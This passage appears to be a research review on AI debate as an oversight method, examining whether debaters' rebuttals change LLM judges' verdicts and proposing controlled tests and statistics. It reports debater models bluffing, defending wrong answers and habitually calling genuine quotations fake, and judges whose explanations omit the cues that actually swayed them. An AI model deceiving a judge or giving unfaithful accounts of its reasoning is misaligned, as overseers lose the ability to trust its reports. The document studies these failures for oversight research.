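Judges would hardly need refutations if they could find every error themselves. Lukassen and colleagues tested whether judges notice broken reasoning unaided. Each of the 500 test items started with two correct answers to a mathematics or science question, one clear and one clumsy. GPT-4-Turbo then rewrote the clear answer's reasoning as nonsense but kept its conclusion. A judge that notices the nonsense should switch to the clumsy answer.

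The main judges in this experiment were typed decision models, which give a probability for each option without writing any text. Five of them, including the commercial model Jev, changed their verdicts on 92% to 99% of the items. Across all eight models, the probability given to the spoiled answer fell by a median of 83 points. So a judge that must answer immediately can still detect bad reasoning.

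But the errors were absurd. In one item, the price of a pen depends on unicorn horns and the square root of a dragon's scale. The judge also saw a sensible answer beside the absurd one and only had to choose between them. Judges need a critic for real mistakes, which are much harder to spot. When shown only a program, Elasky and colleagues' larger Qwen judge accepted about 65% of incorrect programs, and the gpt-oss judge accepted about 40%.

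The same tests show that tone can influence judges more than the quality of the answer does. When the experimenters rewrote the better answer in an emotional tone, a typical decision model's accuracy fell from 99% to 42%, and the tone also misled language-model judges from 2026. The rewriting may also have made the answers less clear. Still, a debater with a sound objection could lose votes by putting it angrily.

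Most other irrelevant cues mainly changed close decisions. The decision models reversed 30% of the verdicts they held with less than 60% confidence and 3% of those they held with more than 90%. If rebuttals work in the same way, they will change few verdicts once an opening speech has made the judge confident.

### Which explanation fits which setting

For the three stronger pairs in Elasky and colleagues' experiment, the judge had usually read a critique, checked it and reached a verdict before the rebuttals began, and later speeches rarely changed that verdict. When these judges were wrong, the debaters were often at fault, because the critic had endorsed the wrong answer.

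In the gpt-oss and smaller Qwen pairs, the critics were weak and the judges checked less when a critic was present. Better rebuttals alone would probably help these pairs little, since the judge in the example above invented a line of code instead of testing a correct objection. The judges of logic problems in Kenton and colleagues' 2024 experiment failed similarly.

The weakened mathematics judge, by contrast, could check little for itself and readily accepted a bluffing critic's claims, so a reply could help it more.

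The hidden-text experiments don't all favour the same explanation. Human judges gave GPT-4 low marks for engaging with its opponent, which suggests that its rebuttals were poor. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment, the judges still had something to learn, but the rebuttals may have given them little new information.

Arnesen and colleagues' result remains the hardest to explain, because their judge gave no written reasons. The judge may not have needed rebuttals on the easy questions. On the hard ones, the debaters may have failed to refute each other's claims, or the judge may have failed to check them.

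## How transcripts mislead, and how to test whether a rebuttal changed the verdict

A transcript records what the debaters said, but not what persuaded the judge. Arnesen and colleagues acknowledge that their transcripts seem to contain refutation, yet they found little evidence that it affected the verdicts. Their sample debate about the travelling family helps explain how both can be true.

### One debate, line by line

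Debater A must argue that the family are missionaries who want to colonise new planets, and Debater B that they are travelling to make money. The judge can't read the story, but software marks which quotations are genuine.

In the openings, A quotes Reba, a member of the family, who looks forward to having "a good-sized community built up" and as many babies as they want. B quotes Grampa, who asks "who made one hundred million dollars out of it" and calls his relatives vultures waiting for him to die. Each side then replies. The table breaks down the published replies, which are abridged.

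| Statement in the second speech | What it is | What the judge can check |
|---|---|---|
| A: Grampa's remark is a personal grievance, not the family's aim | Objection | The remark gives no reason for the journey, so the objection is fair |
| A: Reba's plan shows that they want to colonise planets | Repetition | Nothing new |
| A: The story mentions no financial motive | Assertion | Not checkable without the story |
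| A: A quotation that begins "This planet. It's not big, but" | New evidence | Genuine, but its relevance is unclear |
| B: Reba means having more children, not building a community | Objection | False, because her words include "community" |
| B: The story mentions no religious motive | Assertion | Not checkable without the story |
| B: The family's actions are all about money | Repetition | Nothing new |
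| B: Grampa complains that the "'23 models" of their vehicle were never any good | New evidence | Genuine, but it doesn't explain the journey |

Both debaters begin their replies with almost the same sentence, accusing the opponent of misinterpreting a character's words. They are copies of one model, and one is defending a wrong answer, so the judge can't tell who is right from the accusation alone. The judge has to look at the details of each objection. A's is reasonable, but the judge can reject B's by rereading the quotation in A's opening statement.

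B also misses the better objection that neither of A's quotations in the openings and replies mentions religion, although A has to show that the family are missionaries. B says only that the *story* contains no religious motive, which the judge has to take on trust.

Even if we knew the judge had sided with B, we couldn't tell from the transcript whether B's objection, the new quotation or B's opening had decided the verdict.

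### Replies that answer nothing

Experimenters usually instruct debaters to rebut. Carro and colleagues, for example, told theirs to point out flaws in the opponent's reasoning, counter its criticisms and never concede. So every transcript will contain speeches that sound like rebuttals, even when a debater has nothing useful to say.

Another debate from Arnesen and colleagues shows how empty such a speech can be. The fully trained model argues both sides of the question about the man on his way to see his girlfriend. B, who must argue that the man wanted to marry her forever, quotes the man's rehearsed proposal, in which he says he needs a wife "for at least a year or two". A replies that this quotation isn't in the story, then gives what the man "actually" says, which is the same quotation word for word, and calls it different from B's. A could have made the obvious reply that a year or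 two is not forever.

A had made the same accusation in its opening, before B spoke. The model seems to have learned to habitually call quotations fake.

The same model also debated how many times a Mrs Perkins runs into a woman called Darling. A's second speech repeats A's answer, "Twice", many times and contains no quotations. B replies that the second meeting was between Darling and a man called Carlton. As proof, B quotes a sentence in which Darling and Carlton sit down opposite Mrs Perkins.

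Newer models repeat themselves too. Lai (2026), in *Do LLM Debates Repeat Arguments Differently Across Languages?*, had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Mistral Large 3 debate 71 motions in six languages, with eight speeches per debate. Software split each speech into claims and matched each one with the most similar earlier claim in the same debate. Human annotators compared a sample of these pairs in English and Chinese. After weighting the sample to represent all the claims, Lai estimates that about 55% at least partly repeated an earlier claim, and that about 21% of English claims and 17% of Chinese claims repeated the substance of an earlier one.

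Repetition is hard to count automatically because a real rebuttal also has to return to an earlier claim. Lai took 200 pairs of claims from the most similar tenth and had a model classify the later claim in each, which it labelled as redundant restatement in 28.5% of pairs, rebuttal in 35% and refinement or extension in 36.5%. The similarity score correlated only weakly with the human judgments (rank correlation 0.195). In one Arabic debate, speakers on opposite sides made nearly the same claim, that trust and legal expertise are no excuse for excluding the poor.

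To measure refutation, an analyst has to identify the claim under attack and check whether the reply gives a reason to doubt it. Counting phrases such as "my opponent is wrong" can't show this, and neither can measuring how closely a reply resembles the speech it answers. Even a good reply may not have changed the verdict.

### Good and bad effects that cancel out

An unchanged average can hide rebuttals that correct some verdicts and spoil as many others.

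The group discussions in *SLMJury* had a similar pattern. Three copies of a small Qwen model first judged each answer separately and then discussed any disagreement. Their accuracy was 87.04%, compared with 87.81% for one copy judging alone, but this small difference hid many changed verdicts. In 35–40% of the cases where they disagreed, the others' mistaken reasoning swayed a copy that had been right. Some of the changed verdicts were due to randomness in the models' replies rather than to anything another copy said.

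### Verdicts that the openings had already settled

A judge may have settled on a verdict long before the rebuttals, but readers of a transcript can easily assume that the rebuttals led to the verdict because it comes straight after them. In the counting problem, a judge who has checked the objection in B's opening doesn't need B's rebuttal, however clear and correct it is.

A strong rebuttal can also affect the judge without changing the verdict. Suppose it raises the judge's confidence in the right answer from 95% to 99%. The odds rise from 19:1 to 99:1, about a fivefold increase. A much weaker speech that moves another judge from 45% to 55% multiplies the odds by only about 1.5, but it changes the verdict. An analyst who looks only at verdicts will find an effect only for the weaker speech.

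### What a judge's explanation can tell us

Asking the judge why it decided as it did may not reveal whether a rebuttal changed the verdict. Arnesen and colleagues' judge gave no reasons. Other judges write several paragraphs of explanation, but those may not contain the real reasons.

*The Silent Judge* (2025) describes an experiment in which judges compared two responses, each given an irrelevant label, either a date or a type of author. The experimenters then swapped the labels without changing the responses. Judges consistently favoured responses labelled as new (2025) over those labelled as old (1950). They most preferred responses attributed to an expert, followed by an ordinary human, a language model and an unknown source. Their explanations didn't mention the labels.

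*The Judge Who Never Admits* (2026) uses the same two measures. The *verdict shift rate* is the share of verdicts that change when the labels swap places. The *cue acknowledgment rate* is the share of explanations that mention the label. If the shift rate is high and the acknowledgment rate is low, the labels are influencing the judge in a way its explanations don't reveal.

In these experiments, judges left a real influence out of their explanations. Anyone analyzing debates also has to watch for the opposite error, where a judge credits a rebuttal that made no difference. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) describes both as failures of faithfulness, since a judge can write a persuasive explanation that cites features that did not cause its decision. It proposes keeping the texts the same, changing something irrelevant, and seeing whether the decision or the explanation changes.

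A judge may also discuss rebuttals because it was instructed to. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) prompts its judge to identify every major disagreement, quote both sides and consider whether each rebuttal directly addresses the opponent's claim. A judge that follows this prompt will write at length about the rebuttals even if it would have reached the same verdict without them.

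An experimenter can check such explanations by deleting the rebuttals and asking for the verdict again. The invented figures below describe 1,000 debates.

| | Verdict changes without the rebuttals | Verdict stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation cites a rebuttal | 60 | 640 |
| Explanation cites no rebuttal | 20 | 280 |

The judge cited a rebuttal in 700 debates, but the verdict depended on the rebuttals in only 60 of those (8.6%). When it cited none, the verdict depended on them in 6.7% of debates. A citation from this judge is therefore very weak evidence that the verdict depended on a rebuttal.

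The other 640 explanations needn't all be false. A judge may have two good reasons, either of which would have been enough. If B makes the same objection in the opening and the rebuttal, deleting the rebuttal doesn't change the verdict because the opening still contains the objection. The explanation is wrong only if it implies that the rebuttal was necessary.

### Memorable examples

Researchers often publish the transcripts that best illustrate their argument. This helps explain how a rebuttal could work, but it is a poor way to find out how often it does. In programming debates written by gpt-oss-120B and judged by the smaller gpt-oss-20B, we can work out from the totals Elasky and colleagues report that adding the rebuttals changed 37 of 982 verdicts from wrong to right and 26 from right to wrong. Someone could fill a long appendix with either kind of example, and either selection would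 mislead readers about the overall effect of rebuttals.

The transcripts about the girlfriend and Mrs Perkins are better evidence in this respect because Arnesen and colleagues chose those two questions at random. Two questions are still far too few to show how often their debaters wrote poor rebuttals.

A fair selection of transcripts would include a random sample of all the debates, to show what rebuttals are normally like, and a second random sample of those where the verdict changed, in either direction. The second sample would show what happens when rebuttals seem to matter, including cases where the judge changed its verdict because of its own arithmetic mistake.

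### Five ways to test a rebuttal

All of the following tests give the judge an altered version of the debate and compare its verdicts. They answer different questions.

| Test | What the judge reads | What a difference would show | What else could explain it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deleting rebuttals | Only the openings | The later speeches mattered in some way | New evidence, extra length, who spoke last |
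| Double consultancy | Two cases, each written without sight of the other | It mattered that speakers could read the other side | Different training, different quotations |
| Substituting a known rebuttal | The same debate with a reply known to be good or bad | The judge responds to the quality of a reply | New evidence or a clearer style in the good reply |
| Swapping in another debate's rebuttal | A real reply to some other argument | It mattered that the reply fitted the debate | The judge may punish an obviously misplaced speech |
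| Recording probabilities | The transcript up to each speech in turn | When the judge changed its mind | New evidence, order, extra length |

The simplest test, which Elasky and colleagues used, is to delete the rebuttals and see whether the verdicts change. This measures the combined effect of everything in the later speeches, so it doesn't show what caused a change. The test also misses any benefit that comes from expecting a reply. A debater who knows that the opponent will answer may leave a lie out of its opening, and the opening will still omit that lie after the experimenter deletes the rebuttals.

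*Double consultancy* keeps the total length about the same, since each side still speaks twice. But the speeches are different, so the comparison also depends on which quotations each speaker chose. In Arnesen and colleagues' version, the consultants and debaters had also trained for different tasks. A cleaner version would use one trained debater, keep its opening, and have it write the second speech twice, once after reading the opponent's opening and once without seeing it.

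*Substituting a known rebuttal* tests the judge rather than the debaters. In the family debate, an experimenter could replace A's second speech with the clear objection that Grampa is talking about money someone has already made, not about why the family is travelling now. Another version could use a bad objection of the same length. If the judge treats both alike, it isn't checking the content of the objections.

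The test needs good and bad rebuttals for both sides, because a bad rebuttal against the right answer can only turn a right verdict wrong. Lukassen and colleagues had this problem when they altered answers in other ways. The odds that their judges changed a verdict were about 1.5 times as high when it had been right as when it had been wrong. They attribute this largely to their design, in which most changes could push the judge only away from the right answer.

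Arnesen and colleagues had some of the material for a substitution test. In each of two rounds of training, they generated about 5,000 pairs of second speeches. Both speeches in a pair responded to the same openings, and the judge scored each speech. Experts could label which speech in each pair rebuts the opponent better and check whether the judge's confidence is higher for that speech.

*Swapping in a rebuttal from another debate* works like a placebo. The speech has the right length, tone and position, but it doesn't answer the opponent's argument. It is better to take the speech from a debate on the same question in which the opponent opened with a different argument than from a debate about a different story, because a reply about a mutiny would look absurd in a debate about missionaries.

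*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) shows why a placebo matters. Fourteen judges assessed answers with and without accompanying explanations. When a plausible explanation accompanied wrong answers that a judge had at first considered "definitely incorrect", judges accepted 36–39% of them. They still accepted 10% when the accompanying text was vacuous and gave no support. Without this placebo, the experimenters would have credited the explanations with changes that happen when a judge reads almost anything.

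*Recording the judge's probability after each speech* can show that the openings had already decided the verdict. It also detects changes in confidence that don't change the verdict. But asking the same judge repeatedly may encourage it to defend its first answer. With a model judge, the experimenter can avoid this by getting each probability from a fresh copy that has read only the transcript up to that point. Human judges can't be copied, and a second look may itself improve their verdicts. In Parrish and colleagues' two-turn experiment, judges improved almost as much between their two verdicts when they read no rebuttals as when they did.

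None of these tests alone separates the effect of a rebuttal from the effect of new evidence in the same speech. To separate them, the experimenter can write four equally long versions of B's second speech in the family debate. The probabilities below are invented.

| | No new quotation | New quotation about the vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| No objection | 50% for B | 60% for B |
| Objection to A's quotation | 52% for B | 62% for B |

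The quotation adds ten points with or without the objection, and the objection adds two, so a reader who credited the rebuttal with moving the judge from 50% to 62% would be mostly wrong. If the objection had helped only when the quotation supported it, the bottom-right figure would have been higher than expected from the other three.

### Counting the verdicts that change

Suppose a judge decides 1,000 debates from the openings alone and then again with the rebuttals. The rebuttals correct 40 verdicts and spoil 40. If *c* is the number corrected, *s* the number spoiled and *n* the number of debates, then:

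net gain = (c − s) / n

flip rate = (c + s) / n

standard error of the net gain = √[c + s − (c − s)² / n] / n

Here the net gain is zero and the flip rate is 8%. The standard error is √80 / 1,000, or about 0.9 percentage points, so the 95% confidence interval for the net gain runs from about −1.8 to +1.8 points. These results rule out a large average benefit or harm, but they don't show that the judge ignored the rebuttals.

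The standard error is this small because the same debates appear in both conditions. With 1,000 different debates for each condition and a judge who was 75% accurate in both, it would have been about 1.9 points. The experimenter also couldn't have calculated the flip rate, because no debate would have had two verdicts.

The 8% still doesn't measure influence, because a judge may change its verdict when it reads the same transcript twice. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) lists flip rates on individual questions for GPT-4o-mini, an older model, when choosing the better of two responses. The rate was 0% on one mathematics question and 46% on another. If the model changed its verdict on the latter question after reading a rebuttal, an experimenter would have little reason to attribute the change to the rebuttal.

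The control is to run the judge twice on the openings-only transcripts and twice on the full ones. Suppose that 5% of verdicts change between identical runs in each condition, and 8% change when the rebuttals are added. The rebuttals then account for an excess flip rate of 3 percentage points.

This excess has an exact meaning. For a given debate, let *p* be the judge's chance of being right without the rebuttals and *q* its chance with them. If separate runs are independent, then:

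- two runs without the rebuttals disagree with probability 2p(1 − p);
- two runs with the rebuttals disagree with probability 2q(1 − q);
- one run of each kind disagrees with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p).

The disagreement rate between runs with and without the rebuttals, minus the average disagreement rate between identical runs, is (p − q)², where p and q are the judge's chances of being right without and with the rebuttals. Suppose a judge is right 90% of the time without them and 60% of the time with them. A run with the rebuttals and a run without them will disagree 42% of the time. Two identical runs will disagree 18% of the time without the rebuttals and 48% with them, an average of 33%. The difference between 42% and 33% is 0.09, which is the square of the 0.3 drop in accuracy.

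So an excess of 3% could mean that rebuttals completely reversed 30 verdicts in 1,000, or that they shifted the judge's chance of being right by about 17 points in every debate, up in some and down in others. Running the judge ten or twenty times on each version would show which happened, because it would estimate *p* and *q* separately for each debate.

Random changes inflate the flip rate. They also make the net gain less precise, but they don't bias it, because they cancel on average. Even with the randomness removed from the judge's replies, an irrelevant extra paragraph might change a close decision, so the experimenter still needs the placebo.

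### Which studies report changed verdicts

Most of the experiments on rebuttals report only averages, which give little information about how often a rebuttal changed the verdict. In Arnesen and colleagues' main experiment, debate had an accuracy of 77%. Two sets of verdicts with that accuracy can still differ on up to 46% of questions, if all the mistakes in one set fall on questions that the other gets right.

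| Study | How it varied the rebuttals | What it reports |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues; Kenton and colleagues (2024) | Held debates with more or fewer rounds | Averages |
| Arnesen and colleagues | Compared debate with double consultancy and one-speech debates | Averages |
| Parrish and colleagues, two-turn experiment | Asked for verdicts before and after the rebuttals | Totals of right and wrong verdicts |
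| Kenton and colleagues (2026) | Trained models with and without a rebuttal | Averages during training |
| Elasky and colleagues | Deleted the rebuttals from finished debates | Averages and changed verdicts |
| Carro and colleagues; Rahman and colleagues | Did not vary them | Changed verdicts over the whole debate |

Only Elasky and colleagues both isolated the later speeches and counted the verdicts that changed. They report how many verdicts moved towards accepting or rejecting the answer, along with the change in the error rate. We can use these figures to calculate how many verdicts the rebuttals corrected and how many they made wrong.

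| Pair and task | Debates | Corrected | Spoiled | Flip rate | Net gain (points) | Standard error (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini, puzzles | 120 | 1 | 0 | 0.8% | +0.8 | 0.8 |
| Opus, puzzles | 119 | 4 | 3 | 5.9% | +0.8 | 2.2 |
| Larger Qwen, code | 976 | 14 | 22 | 3.7% | −0.8 | 0.6 |
| gpt-oss, code | 982 | 37 | 26 | 6.4% | +1.1 | 0.8 |
| Smaller Qwen, code | 988 | 67 | 65 | 13.4% | +0.2 | 1.2 |

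None of the net gains is statistically distinguishable from zero. The experiment was much more sensitive on code than on puzzles. For the Opus pair, the experiment would usually have missed a true gain of less than about six points. The smaller Qwen pair resembles the invented example above, with many changes in both directions and almost no effect on accuracy.

The published comparison doesn't include a rerun of the same transcripts, so some of these changes may be random. This hardly matters for Gemini, since only one verdict changed. For the others, the direction of the changes partly makes up for the missing rerun, because random changes would go from accepting to rejecting about as often as the reverse.

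The smaller Qwen judge did not. It moved from rejecting to accepting 104 times and the other way 28 times. If the 132 changes were random, we would expect about 66 in each direction, give or take six. Chance would almost never produce a split this uneven, so the later speeches did influence this judge. But those speeches include the proposer's defence of its answer, and the judge may have been swayed by repeated insistence rather than by a good argument. Testing the judge with a swapped rebuttal would help to distinguish these explanations.

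The changes for Opus and the larger Qwen judge are consistent with chance. The gpt-oss judge moved towards rejection 39 times and towards acceptance 24 times, which is suggestive but not quite statistically significant.

Kenton and colleagues' 2026 experiment would be a good one to test this way, because rebuttals seemed to help most there. Their averages come from separate training runs, so the solver, the critic and the judge's verdicts all differ between formats. They could take finished debates from the run with rebuttals, remove Alice's reply and give the rest to the weakened judge again. That judge already votes eight times on each exchange, so controlling for random changes would need no extra judging. Replacing her reply with one she wrote to a different critique would show whether the judge responds to what she says or only to her speaking last.
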